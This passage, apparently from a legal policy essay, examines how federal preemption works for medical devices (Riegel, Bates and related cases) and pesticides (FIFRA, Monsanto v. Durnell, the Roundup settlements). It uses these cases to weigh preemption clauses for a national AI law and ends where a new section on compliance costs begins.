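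The answer to the first question was yes. In *Lohr*, the FDA had only checked that one product resembled another. Here, it had reviewed the catheter for safety, and Medtronic had to make it almost exactly as the approved application described. A company in that position can't redesign its product to satisfy a jury without going back to the agency.

On the second question, the Court gave "requirements" its usual broad meaning, which includes the duties on which injury lawsuits are based. The Riegels argued that New York's duty of care applies to all products and so was not a requirement "with respect to" devices. The Court rejected this argument because the lawsuit applied the general duty to a particular catheter. The natural gas ruling described earlier was more favorable to state laws that cover all businesses, but it concerned implied preemption. An express clause like this one can preempt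 even a general state duty.

#### Juries and the patients who aren't in court

Justice Scalia's opinion also gave a policy reason for treating jury verdicts no better than state regulations. State officials writing a rule might, like the FDA, weigh the lives a device saves against the deaths it causes. A jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", because the patients who benefited are not in the courtroom. A state that required safer but less effective catheters would disrupt the federal balance whether it acted through a regulator or a jury.

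This is the best argument for preempting lawsuits over a product that experts have reviewed, though Scalia overstated it. Manufacturers can call witnesses to describe a device's benefits, and in many states a jury must weigh those benefits before it can find a design defective. But each jury decides about one injured person, and verdicts across fifty states could place conflicting demands on the same design.

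Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, thought the majority had misread Congress's intent. She argued that Congress added the clause to deal with state approval systems like California's. Nobody in the hearings or debates had proposed ending injury suits, although everyone knew about the Dalkon Shield cases. Congress had also created no federal claim for damages, so the majority's reading left many patients with no way to recover them. She found it hard to believe that Congress would do this "without comment" in a law meant to protect patients.

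Ginsburg's other main argument was a comparison with drugs. The FDA reviewed new drugs at least as rigorously as devices, and patients had sued drug makers throughout. If jury verdicts wrecked the FDA's balancing of risk and benefit, they should have done so with drugs. Scalia replied that Congress had written a preemption clause for devices and none for drugs, and that the Court had not yet decided whether drug approval barred lawsuits. A year later the Court ruled for the patient in the brand-name drug case mentioned earlier. Scalia's textual point still holds after that ruling, but Ginsburg's practical one looks stronger, since federal drug approval and lawsuits have continued side by side.

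She also mentioned less drastic ways to respect the FDA's work. A manufacturer could try to prove an actual conflict between the lawsuit and the approval, or could show the jury the approval as evidence of due care. The majority's reading made those defences unnecessary and barred strong and weak cases alike. Riegel might well have lost at trial, given how his doctor used the catheter.

Justice Stevens's opinion is the most instructive for a drafter. He agreed with Ginsburg about the history and found no sign that Congress had thought lawsuits were hindering the development of devices. But he voted for Medtronic because the word "requirement" covered the duties that the Riegels relied on, whether or not Congress had realised it. The FDA's position also changed. Its former chief counsel wrote in 1997 that approval and lawsuits usually operated independently and protected patients in different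 ways, but by the time of *Riegel* the agency was supporting Medtronic. If a drafter lets the regulator decide whether approval blocks lawsuits, the answer may therefore change with each administration.

### What is left: parallel claims

The Court left parallel claims open, but *Buckman* makes them difficult to bring. Two years after *Riegel*, the Eighth Circuit considered both rulings in *In re Medtronic, Inc., Sprint Fidelis Leads Products Liability Litigation* (2010), a case about wires in implanted defibrillators. The court saw only a "narrow gap" for patients (quoted in Mondaq, 2010). The express preemption clause bars a patient's claim unless the conduct violates the federal statute, and *Buckman* bars the claim if the patient is suing *because* the conduct violates that statute.

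The distinction is easier to follow with an invented example. Suppose the wire in an approved heart device breaks.

- The patient argues that a thicker wire would have been safer. The FDA approved the thin one, so section 360k bars the claim.
- The patient argues that the company hid failed tests from the FDA. That is a claim about deceiving the agency, and *Buckman* bars it.
- The patient argues that the factory made this wire thinner than the approved specification, and that state law had always required careful manufacture. This claim can survive.

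If every wire matched the specification and the specification itself was bad, none of these arguments works, however many people were hurt.

Even a good claim of the third kind may be dismissed early, because the patient's complaint has to describe how the company departed from a federal requirement. The detailed specifications are in the approval file, much of which is confidential, and a patient usually can't demand the company documents that would reveal a breach until the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

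Courts disagree about how much to expect from patients at this stage. A digest of the Tenth Circuit's *Caplinger v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2015) compares some of their rulings. The Seventh Circuit revived a case against Stryker in which the patient had lacked access to the approval papers. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of another case because the patient had not identified a parallel federal duty.

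Courts also disagree about which federal rules can support a patient's claim. All devices must be made under the FDA's rules on good manufacturing practice, as *Reassessing the Regulation of High Risk Medical Device Cases* (2019) explains, and a patient can read those rules without seeing any company's files. Tarloff (2011), in *Medical Devices and Preemption*, found that the Fifth and Seventh Circuits allowed claims based on these rules, while several courts, including the Eighth Circuit, did not. Patients in Chicago, which is in the Seventh Circuit, have therefore had different rights under the same national statute from patients in St. Louis, which is in the Eighth.

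Manufacturers are still winning many of these arguments. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York recommended dismissing most of the claims against the maker of an approved cochlear implant. Faegre Drinker's *NY Federal Court Ruling Strengthens FDA Preemption for Class III Device Manufacturers* (2025), written by defence lawyers, welcomes the recommendation, which still needed a district judge's approval at the time.

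A regulator can also make suing harder by not publishing reports of device failures. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let the makers of about 100 types of device report many malfunctions and injuries in summaries that it did not publish. It received 5.8 million reports this way, while its public database received 8.2 million. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but that additional unpublished reports had no effect. This difference was not due to preemption. Patients are unlikely to sue over a device failure if they never hear about other failures.

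### What patients recovered

Patients have won large settlements over devices that came through the lighter route. Rogers mentions one of about $1 billion, in 2023 dollars, over Stryker hip implants. Johnson & Johnson's DePuy unit agreed in 2013 to pay about $2.5 billion over its ASR metal-on-metal hips, which shed metal particles into some patients' bodies. Both companies had sold the hips under 510(k) clearances, so neither could use *Riegel* to end the design claims.

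The Sprint Fidelis wires had premarket approval. In October 2010, the Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the patients' claims, reasoning that the patients would need to persuade a jury that the wires should have differed from what the FDA approved. Medtronic still agreed that month to pay $268 million to settle Sprint Fidelis cases. A company may prefer to settle when an appeal is undecided and other suits are pending in state courts.

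Essure, a small metal coil for permanent contraception, also had premarket approval, but this did not block every claim. Some women's claims survived preemption rulings, and in 2020 Essure's owner, Bayer, announced that it would pay about $1.6 billion to resolve roughly 90% of nearly 39,000 claims. That is about $45,000 a claim, compared with around $300,000 for each of the roughly 8,000 patients covered by the DePuy settlement.

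We can't attribute that difference to preemption, because the cases differed in other ways. The DePuy money was for people who had already needed surgery to remove a hip, while the Essure claims covered a wide range of injuries, some much harder to trace to the device. The cases also arose in different years and different courts, against companies with different reasons to settle. The two routes handle different kinds of devices, too, since the FDA gives its full review to those that are new or unusually risky. The settlements are evidence that approval makes suing harder but not always hopeless, but we can't use them to measure how much compensation patients lost because of *Riegel*.

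### Did preemption make devices safer or more innovative?

The few studies that follow many firms over time are more useful here. Galasso and Luo tracked 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020, using applications to the FDA and records of mass litigation in the federal courts. To isolate the effect of *Riegel*, they compared devices with premarket approval to 510(k) devices that had drawn unusually many reports of harm. After 2008, the yearly chance that a firm faced mass litigation over a type of device fell by 3.1 percentage points for the approved devices, relative to the others. This drop is substantial, since the chance averaged only 0.4% in the full dataset, which includes many safer products.

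The result fits what lawyers would expect, but it only compares approved devices with 510(k) devices. Hip implants and other 510(k) devices led to enormous lawsuits after 2008, so some of the gap may reflect a rise in those cases as well as a fall in cases over approved devices. The study also measures only mass litigation in federal court, so it misses patients who sued alone in state court or couldn't find a lawyer.

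Across all devices, the study found that a company was about 40% less likely to apply to market a new product while litigation over the same type of product was going on, which typically took seven years. The slowdown ended soon after the litigation did, and it didn't affect the company's other product types or its patenting. This effect is much milder than the one manufacturers warn about. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, the same economists' study of the suppliers of implant materials, found greater damage.

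For approved devices, litigation was associated with a 12-percentage-point drop in the yearly chance of a new application before *Riegel*, and with a change close to zero afterwards. But so few approved devices faced litigation after 2008 that the later estimate's margin of error includes the earlier figure, so the slowdown may not have disappeared. The economists suggest that the surviving suits concerned manufacturing faults, which give a company less reason to hold back a new design. This explanation is plausible, but their data can't confirm it.

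In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) found that approvals in high-risk product categories rose after *Riegel*, relative to low-risk ones, apparently because companies were responding to their reduced liability. The extra devices might be valuable treatments that lawsuits had been discouraging, or they might be products that deserved more caution, and a count of approvals can't distinguish the two. Shielding a product's maker can also leave whoever uses it on other people as the remaining target for lawsuits. The study found changes in how doctors treated patients that are consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to physicians.

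The evidence on safety is less direct. Galasso and Luo found that devices introduced during and after litigation generated fewer reports of death and injury, and that these made up a smaller share of all reports about the devices. They had no data on how many patients used each device, so they couldn't calculate injury rates. They also found that companies filed more safety-related patents while litigation was under way. If lawsuits push companies towards safer designs, a ruling that blocks lawsuits removes some of that pressure.

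Rogers supports this with a different method, comparing device types that the FDA moved into a lower risk class with similar types that it left alone. When the agency moved devices from Class III to Class II, patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140% to 315%, with no statistically significant increase in serious injuries. When it moved devices from Class II to Class I, which mostly requires registration, serious injuries fell. Rogers thinks this is because companies lost a legal defence based on having met federal requirements. The improvement was concentrated among large firms, which have more to lose in court than small firms that can go bankrupt. A later round of deregulation, after companies had already lost that defence, had no detectable effect on safety.

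These were established products whose faults engineers already understood, so the finding is a poor guide to a new heart valve, or to any technology whose ways of failing are still being discovered. None of the three studies measures how *Riegel* affected recalls or injury rates. There is decent evidence that the ruling reduced lawsuits, weaker evidence that it encouraged new products, and almost no direct evidence about whether it made patients safer.

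### The price of a single standard

The courts protected device makers from lawsuits roughly in proportion to how closely the FDA had reviewed their products. The maker of a balloon catheter that had been through the full review got a great deal of protection, while the maker of a pacemaker lead that had been through the 20-hour review got hardly any. This makes sense because a jury can overrule an expert agency's judgment about safety only if the agency has made one by weighing the design's risks and benefits. The agency makes no such judgment when it only compares the design with an older one or checks that the paperwork is complete.

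Copying the clause into an AI law may not produce the same result. In *Lohr* the Court relied on an FDA regulation that limited preemption to federal requirements specific to a device, and the clause's own words, "different from, or in addition to", don't contain that limit. If Congress wants protection under a national AI law to depend on real review rather than the filing of safety reports, it should put that condition in the statute. The wording matters more now that the Court has relied on *Riegel* in its 2026 pesticide ruling.

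The device statute also produced less uniformity than its wording suggests. Manufacturers of approved devices got one federal standard for design and labelling, which helps companies that sell the same product in every state. But the makers of cleared devices, who are far more numerous, still face the tort law of all fifty states. Disputes over approved devices have moved to parallel claims, whose outcome depends partly on which federal circuit hears the case.

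Because of the uniformity that manufacturers did get, someone hurt by an approved device made exactly to specification usually can't recover damages from the manufacturer, even if the design later proves to be poor. Congress could have created a federal right to damages or a compensation fund to replace the state claims. It did neither in 1976, probably because, as Stevens and Ginsburg both thought, it didn't realise that it was taking those claims away.

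## Pesticides: a national label with state control of use

Congress wrote a narrower preemption clause for pesticides than for medical devices, where the clause covers nearly everything about a device that bears on safety. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) puts the pesticide label under national control and lets states decide whether people may sell or spray the product there. It is one of the closest existing parallels to a law that would set national rules for AI models and leave AI use to the states. In June 2026 the Supreme Court made FIFRA's label clause a much stronger defence against lawsuits.

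### A ceiling for labels and a floor for use

Subsection (a) of the U.S. Code's *§ 136v. Authority of States* lets a state "regulate the sale or use" of a federally registered pesticide. The state can add restrictions, but it can't permit anything that federal law prohibits. Subsection (b) bars states from imposing labelling or packaging requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Subsection (c) lets a state register additional uses of a pesticide to meet special local needs.

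The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides what goes on a pesticide's label. A manufacturer sends the agency the product's formula, test data, information about possible harms and a proposed label. According to the Supreme Court in *Durnell*, the EPA may register the pesticide only if it concludes that the product will not generally cause unreasonable harm and the label contains every necessary warning and nothing false or misleading. A pesticide whose label does not meet these requirements is "misbranded" and illegal to sell. Once the EPA approves a label, the manufacturer must use it and usually needs permission to change it.

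Federal review used to be much weaker. Under the original 1947 act, the Secretary of Agriculture could not refuse to register a pesticide, so registration was poor evidence that a product was safe or adequately labeled. Congress gave the EPA its present powers in 1972. A national AI law that only required developers to file safety reports would resemble the 1947 act more than the current one.

The label also binds the people who use the product. A farmer who sprays in a way the label doesn't allow breaks federal law, even if the state has no rule against it. States add their own restrictions to those on the label, so they share control of use with the federal government.

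### How far the comparison with AI holds

A pesticide manufacturer, like an AI developer, sells one product across the country and knows more than anyone else about how it was made. The harm the product does depends heavily on who uses it, where and how. Fifty different labels would be a nuisance for the manufacturer, but most farmers need to learn only one state's spraying rules. An AI law could copy this arrangement by making developers answer to a national agency for their testing and safety documents and letting states decide whether a school, an employer or a therapist may use the product.

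FIFRA leaves states far more power than they would have under what most people would call "national rules for models". A state can't change a weedkiller's label, but it can ban the weedkiller. The equivalent for AI would be to let California ban the sale of a particular frontier model, which is not what developers mean when they ask for a single national standard. FIFRA's label clause also leaves in place the state duty to design a reasonably safe product, which for an AI developer would apply to the model itself.

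The reasons for local control differ too. Pesticides behave differently in different soils and climates, and a town that drinks from a nearby lake has reason to be stricter. The homework chatbot gives the same answers in Nevada and Maine. States have different school systems and licensing rules for therapists, and their voters may want different things, but a state can't cite its soil or climate to explain why it needs an unusual chatbot law.

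As with medical devices, federal review matters most. Congress has not given any agency the power to approve individual AI models, so a clause copied from FIFRA would displace state rules without replacing them with a comparable federal review.

### A small town's spraying permits

In 1985 the town of Casey, Wisconsin, which had 400 to 500 residents, began requiring a permit to spray pesticides from the air or to apply them to public land or private land open to the public. People had to request a permit at least 60 days ahead, and violators could be fined up to $5,000. Ralph Mortier asked to spray part of his land from the air. The town refused and limited where he could spray from the ground, so he sued.

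Wisconsin's highest court ruled for Mortier by four votes to three. In *Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier* (1991), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the town. Congress had confirmed the power of "a State" to regulate pesticide use and had not mentioned towns, but the majority reasoned that a town is part of its state and that each state could decide whether to share that power with its towns.

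The majority also rejected field preemption. If Congress had meant to take over all pesticide regulation, it would have had no reason to add a clause forbidding state rules on labels. FIFRA has no permit system for spraying, so Casey's ordinance did not duplicate a federal one. Mortier warned that gypsy moths would escape control under thousands of contradictory local rules. The Court replied that Congress was free to act on that concern but had not yet done so.

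A narrow preemption clause can therefore help protect the state laws outside it, because it is evidence that Congress did not intend to displace all state law. The protection isn't complete, as the carmaker's victory in *Geier* showed nine years later.

Justice Scalia agreed with the result but objected to how the majority treated the committee reports. The Senate Agriculture Committee had written that the bill should be understood to deprive local governments of all authority over pesticides. The majority answered that the statute's words did not do this. Scalia thought the committees had plainly wanted to exclude towns, and that the case showed such reports are an unreliable guide to what courts will do. If Congress wants to override or preserve New York City's law on hiring tools, it should mention cities in the statute itself.

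Casey's victory was short-lived. Rutrick (1993), in *Local Pesticide Regulation Since Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier*, counted about 83,000 local governments in the country and noted that the ruling let each state decide what role to give them. More than 40 states now bar or sharply limit local pesticide rules, including Wisconsin, which did so within a few years of the decision. A federal law that protects state rules on AI use may not protect city rules, since a state can still override them.

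### What states did with their power over use

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that farmers used for decades on crops such as citrus fruit and almonds. Several studies linked exposure before birth to problems in children's brain development. In 2015 the EPA proposed ending the use of chlorpyrifos on food crops, but in 2017, under a new administration, it rejected a petition asking it to do so.

Hawaii banned chlorpyrifos in 2018 but let growers apply for temporary permits for a period. California then reached an agreement with manufacturers that ended nearly all sales in February 2020 and nearly all use at the end of that year. California growers, who had applied more than 900,000 pounds of it in 2017, had to find other ways to control pests, and the state set aside more than $5 million to help develop them. The effect on children's health is much harder to measure.

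On the day chlorpyrifos sales ended in California, Corteva, then the largest American producer, announced that it would stop making the pesticide because demand had fallen. Other companies continued to make it. California's decision probably contributed to Corteva's, though sales had been declining for years. A state rule on use can therefore affect a product's supply elsewhere without changing its label, and the same could happen if a large state restricted a popular chatbot.

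The EPA ended the use of chlorpyrifos on food crops in 2021, after a federal appeals court ordered it to act. Another appeals court overturned that decision in 2023. The bans in Hawaii and California remained in force throughout, so families and growers there had a stable rule while the national one changed repeatedly.

States have also set cut-off dates for spraying. In 2016 the EPA approved new versions of the weedkiller dicamba for use on soybean and cotton plants bred to tolerate it. Dicamba can drift onto neighbouring fields, especially in hot weather, and in 2017 it damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of other soybeans. Arkansas received about 1,000 complaints that year. In 2018 it banned most spraying after April 15, and complaints fell to about 200. Some growers thought the date was so early that it made the product nearly useless. In 2020 the EPA added national cut-off dates,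 which were later in the season than Arkansas's.

Arkansas could set a date by which farmers had to stop spraying, even though the federal label allowed later spraying, because this was a rule about use. Ordering the manufacturer to print that date on the label would have been a labelling requirement.

Some states had instead issued dicamba labels stricter than the national one, using their power under subsection (c) to register products for special local needs. In 2020 the EPA told them to use subsection (a) for such restrictions, because subsection (c) exists to permit additional uses. States could still set earlier cut-off dates, but they had to adopt them as rules for users. A state law on AI could run into the same problem if it imposed a sensible limit on use through a requirement about the developer's documents.

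### Peanut farmers and a label that nobody had checked

In March 2000 the EPA registered Strongarm, a new weedkiller made by Dow. On the label, Dow recommended it "in all areas where peanuts are grown". Farmers in western Texas, where the soil is alkaline, used it that spring. Twenty-nine of them said it stunted their peanuts and failed to control the weeds. Dow sent experts to inspect the fields, and before the next season the EPA approved a new label for Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico with a warning not to use Strongarm on soil with a pH of 7.2 or more.

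When the farmers prepared to sue, Dow went to court first and argued that FIFRA preempted their claims. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bates et al. v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005) explains why the EPA had never decided whether Strongarm suited the farmers' soil. In 1978 Congress let the agency stop checking whether pesticides work so that it could concentrate on dangers to health and the environment, and the EPA issued a general waiver the next year. It later stated that approving a label did not mean that the pesticide would work or would leave crops unharmed.

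The Court held that FIFRA preempts a state duty only if it meets two conditions:

1. The duty is a requirement for labelling or packaging.
2. It is "in addition to or different from" what FIFRA requires.

Claims that Dow had designed, made or tested Strongarm badly did not meet the first condition, because the duties to do those things properly don't require a company to put anything on a label. The claim that Dow had broken its express warranty didn't meet it either, because Dow had chosen to make that promise. All these claims could therefore go ahead.

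The fraud and failure-to-warn claims did involve labelling requirements, so the Court turned to the second condition. FIFRA forbids false statements and inadequate warnings. If Texas law imposed an equivalent duty, the farmers could bring a parallel claim. The Court cited its pacemaker decision, which allows patients to bring such claims over medical devices. The two laws don't have to use the same words, but a company shouldn't be liable under the state's labelling rule unless it has also broken the federal one. The Court sent the case back to the lower court to compare the state and federal requirements.

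The EPA's regulations can narrow what states may require. If a federal regulation assigns the word "CAUTION" to a class of pesticide, a farmer can't win damages by arguing that the label should have carried the stronger word "DANGER".

Dow and the federal government warned that juries in fifty states would create a "crazy-quilt" of standards. The Court found no evidence that this had happened during decades of lawsuits over pesticides. It also noted that the government had taken the farmers' side only five years earlier. The government made a similar reversal over medical devices.

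#### Pressure to change the product

The lower court in *Bates* had held that federal law preempted any claim that would "induce" Dow to change its label. It treated even a claim about bad design as a labelling claim, because a company that lost such a case might respond with a new warning. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this test. It defined a requirement as "a rule of law that must be obeyed", and told judges to look at what the state's rule requires rather than guess how a company will react to a verdict. The Court gave the example of a state that bans a pesticide because one of its approved uses is unsafe, which is still a rule about sale even though the manufacturer might well change the label in response.

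The same reasoning would help a state defend a chatbot law. If Congress barred state "requirements for the training of AI models" and a state prohibited companies from offering children a chatbot that encourages self-harm, the homework company might press its developer to retrain the model. Under *Bates*, that pressure would not make the state's law a training requirement, because the law requires a safe product but lets the company choose how to provide it. This test is more favourable to states than one based on whether retraining is the only way to comply. The developer could still argue that the state law impliedly conflicts with the national one, and a clause covering laws "related to" models would strengthen the developer's case. Congress could prevent much of this dispute by stating which test applies.

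### Monsanto v. Durnell

John Durnell used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. Most versions of Roundup contained glyphosate. The EPA first registered glyphosate products in 1974, and from 1991 it repeatedly concluded that the chemical was unlikely to cause cancer in people. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. The EPA reviewed the chemical again and kept its position, which regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union share.

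Durnell sued Monsanto in Missouri in 2019. A jury agreed that Roundup's label should have carried a cancer warning and awarded him $1.25 million. Missouri's courts upheld the verdict and rejected Monsanto's argument that FIFRA preempted such claims, as most other courts had. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court accepted the argument by seven votes to two.

#### Why the approved label counts as a requirement

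Both sides accepted that Missouri's tort duty was a labelling requirement, so Justice Kavanaugh's opinion depended on what federal law required of Monsanto. The EPA had to decide that Roundup's label contained every necessary warning before approving it, and Monsanto then had to use that label. Kavanaugh concluded that federal law required Monsanto to sell Roundup without a cancer warning unless the EPA approved or ordered a change. That requirement clearly differed from Missouri's duty to add a cancer warning.

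Durnell argued that the state and federal duties were parallel because Missouri law and FIFRA both require adequate warnings. The majority thought this comparison was too general. If a court described both duties as "warn people properly", almost any state labelling duty would match a federal one, and the preemption clause would preempt very little.

The Court relied heavily on *Riegel*, the balloon catheter case. The device clause and the pesticide clause have nearly the same wording. Kavanaugh reasoned that if the FDA's approval of one catheter creates a federal requirement, the EPA's approval of one label does too.

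*Bates* was a harder precedent for Kavanaugh because it had allowed lawsuits over labels that the EPA had approved. He distinguished it by the kind of claim involved. The EPA reviews whether a pesticide is safe, but not whether it works. It had not checked the promise about peanuts on Strongarm's label, but it had repeatedly studied whether glyphosate causes cancer.

That difference is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, and it fits the pattern in device law. It is less convincing as an account of what *Bates* decided, because the Court based its main holding on the phrase "in addition to or different from" and mentioned the missing review mainly as background and in a secondary argument.

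#### The dissent

Justice Gorsuch joined Justice Jackson's dissent, so the vote did not follow the Court's usual political lines. Jackson argued that the federal requirement is FIFRA's own ban on misbranding, which continues to apply after the EPA approves a label. She cited a provision that treats registration as evidence of compliance but never as a defence to an offence under the act. She reasoned that if an approved label can still break federal law, approval can't determine what that law requires.

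Jackson's best example also involved Roundup. The label that the EPA approved in 1999 for a ready-to-use version did not warn of leaks. The agency soon found that the product could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions, and it fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide. On her reading, a state could also have required the missing warning, because federal law already required it.

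Kavanaugh answered that the provision concerns federal enforcement and doesn't apply to state lawsuits. He added that the government had told the Court that the EPA doesn't punish companies for using labels it has approved. The leak case seems to conflict with that assurance. But his broader worry about fairness is reasonable, since a company should not ordinarily pay damages for following an instruction it had no power to change.

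Jackson disputed that Monsanto was powerless to add a cancer warning. She found at least six occasions on which the EPA had let manufacturers add cancer warnings for particular states without prior approval, and one of those manufacturers was a subsidiary of Bayer, Monsanto's parent company. The majority replied that it would reach the same conclusion even if Monsanto could have added the warning voluntarily, because a state that makes an optional warning compulsory has still added a requirement. That is a strong answer given the wording of the clause, and it shows how much state law the phrase "in addition to" can displace when an agency has approved the whole label.

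#### What if the agency never considered the danger?

Parts of the opinion imply that any approved label fully settles the federal position on safety, since the EPA can't approve a label that lacks a necessary warning. Elsewhere, Kavanaugh stresses that Monsanto was relying on the EPA's "specific determination" about glyphosate and cancer. A lawsuit over a disease the EPA had never considered would fail under the first reading but might survive under the second. Targ, Leopold and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, seem aware of this. In *Supreme Court*, they advise manufacturers to build a clear record of what the EPA has examined.

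Durnell also worried about evidence that appears after approval. The majority pointed out that manufacturers must report new information about harm, that the EPA must review each registration every 15 years, and that anyone can ask it to reconsider and then challenge its answer in court. These safeguards depend on a regulator that is sometimes slow or wrong. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's most recent decision on glyphosate and human health because the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion about cancer. The Supreme Court mentioned this ruling only in a citation.

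#### Justice Thomas's doubts about agencies

Justice Thomas joined the majority opinion in full but questioned whether parts of FIFRA are constitutional. He thought Congress's power over interstate commerce probably doesn't extend to how people use weedkiller in their own gardens. He also doubted that Congress may let an agency write rules backed by criminal penalties, or that an agency's decision counts as one of the "Laws" that the Supremacy Clause places above state law.

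No other justice joined Thomas, so his doubts don't limit the decision. But they are a reason to put the main national duties for AI developers, and their effect on state law, in the statute itself. If those duties existed only in an agency's approvals, a later Court that agreed with him could undo both the duties and the preemption.

### What happened to the Roundup claims

By Bayer's count, people had brought nearly 200,000 Roundup claims by late 2025. The company had settled about 130,000 of them or found them ineligible, leaving about 65,000 pending, and had paid roughly $11 billion. *Durnell* removed the main argument behind most of the pending claims. In a statement carried by High Plains Journal's *High court sides with Monsanto on Roundup cancer warning label*, Monsanto said failure-to-warn claims made up the vast majority of the litigation and that it expected courts to dismiss them.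 In *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, a summary from an Iowa State University law centre, Hjelmaas likewise concluded that the ruling effectively ended the primary theory of liability.

Many patients will still receive money, because Monsanto proposed a nationwide settlement in February, before it knew how the Court would rule. A Missouri judge approved the settlement on November 20, though someone could still appeal. Lieb (2026) reported in *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer* that Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades, including to people who fall ill in future years. Average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on factors such as the patient's age and how they used Roundup. Some of the patients' lawyers thought this was too little, but others preferred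 it because, after June, patients would probably have received nothing without it.

Both sides negotiated the settlement while Monsanto still faced a real risk of losing, so it is a poor measure of what a claim is worth after *Durnell*. A person hurt by a different pesticide with an EPA-approved label would have much less to bargain with.

Under *Bates*, FIFRA's label clause does not bar claims about defective design, faulty manufacture, careless testing or broken express warranties, and *Durnell* did not overrule that part of the decision. Targ and colleagues add claims about fraud unrelated to the label and about harm from how someone applied or disposed of a pesticide. It is uncertain how much these claims will help plaintiffs, because it is usually easier to argue that a product needed a warning than to prove that a chemical is defective however it is labelled. The Court in *Bates* observed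 that most safety improvements in pesticides come from better warnings and instructions rather than new designs.

Companies may also argue that FIFRA impliedly preempts the surviving claims. The Supreme Court did not decide Monsanto's implied preemption argument in *Durnell* because it did not need to.

States have kept their largest power, which is to ban a pesticide's sale. Missouri could ban Roundup, but a Missouri jury can't award damages for the lack of a cancer warning on the label. This makes sense if the aim is a single national label, which a ban leaves intact, but less sense if the aim is to limit the burden states can put on a manufacturer. A ban on future sales also does nothing for someone who already has cancer.

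### What the lawsuits uncovered

The *Bates* opinion quotes an earlier court's view that lawsuits can expose new dangers and prompt companies or the EPA to improve a label. The peanut farmers' case only partly supports that view. The soil problem became known because crops failed and farmers complained, and the warning was on the label before the litigation had made any real progress. The lawsuit was about who should pay for the lost crops.

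The Roundup cases revealed more, because the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand Monsanto's internal documents. Emails that became public in 2017 showed company scientists discussing how to draft research that outside academics would sign. One email suggested that Monsanto had done this with an influential 2000 review of glyphosate's safety. Monsanto denied ghostwriting the review. The journal that published it retracted it in late 2025, citing doubts about its authorship and its reliance on the company's unpublished studies. Regulators had cited the review for years without discovering these problems.

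In another email, from 2003, a Monsanto toxicologist warned colleagues not to say that Roundup does not cause cancer, because the company had not done the necessary tests on the complete product. Roundup also contains ingredients that help glyphosate stick to leaves and enter them, but the EPA's cancer reviews had focused on glyphosate itself. An AI regulator that tested only a model could miss harm in the same way, because people use products that combine the model with instructions, filters and other software.

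None of these documents proves that Roundup causes cancer. The international cancer agency based its conclusion on published research, not the lawsuits, and most national regulators still disagree with it. If the regulators are right, Bayer has paid billions of dollars over a product that did not cause the plaintiffs' illnesses. The litigation also led Bayer to remove glyphosate from the Roundup it sells for home gardens and to consider withdrawing the product from American farms.

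The lawsuits were therefore more useful for checking the evidence than for settling the scientific question. Congress could get some of the same benefit without jury trials by letting a regulator demand a company's internal research and emails, and by requiring the regulator to publish what it finds. The EPA can already require more data from pesticide makers, but it was the patients' lawyers who made Monsanto's emails public.

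## What one national rule would save

A single national label saves a pesticide manufacturer from having to print a different one for each state. The amount of work a single national rule would save an AI company depends on how state rules differ and on whether the company sells models or products built on them.

### The case for a single rule

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that companies build the most advanced AI systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. They added that protection shouldn't depend on a person's zip code, which is a reason to extend safety rules as well as to simplify them. (Trahan has since moved towards a federal minimum that states could exceed.) Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) make an economic argument in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*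 Developing a model is expensive, serving one more customer costs little, and customers everywhere buy much the same thing. In such a market, companies probably lose more from differing rules than customers gain from local ones.

Another complaint is that one large state can set the rule for everybody. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) of the R Street Institute told a House subcommittee that California and New York should not dictate AI policy for the whole nation. He argued that states can't serve as laboratories for policy if companies everywhere have to follow the most aggressive state's rules. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, likewise say that the most restrictive state effectively binds national businesses.

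Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on small firms. The Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that big technology companies can manage the cost of differing state rules, while start-ups can't afford the lawyers. Some opponents of preemption agree about the cost. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) criticised the ten-year ban that the House had approved, but accepted that preemption would in principle spare small firms high compliance costs.

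California's figures support the point about fixed costs. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, from August 2025, estimates that complying with new rules on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions costs a small business $16,377 a year and a typical one $20,431. The small business pays about 80% as much, probably out of far less revenue.

The last argument is that the federal government has expertise that states lack. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. Federal experts have access to classified systems, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, already evaluates advanced models. Thierer makes the same case. This expertise is a good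 reason for the federal government to test models, but a weaker reason to stop a state from requiring a published safety report. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* argues that AI's importance to national security gives Congress a reason to regulate it but doesn't show that states can't. When Lehane wrote in July, the government had not yet finished its framework for testing models.

Advocates often complain both that large states set rules for the whole country and that companies face a patchwork of state rules, but a single rule can't fully cause both problems. If companies follow California's rule everywhere, they don't pay to comply with fifty versions, though the rule may be bad and nobody in Nevada voted for the legislators who wrote it.

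### When different rules cost more

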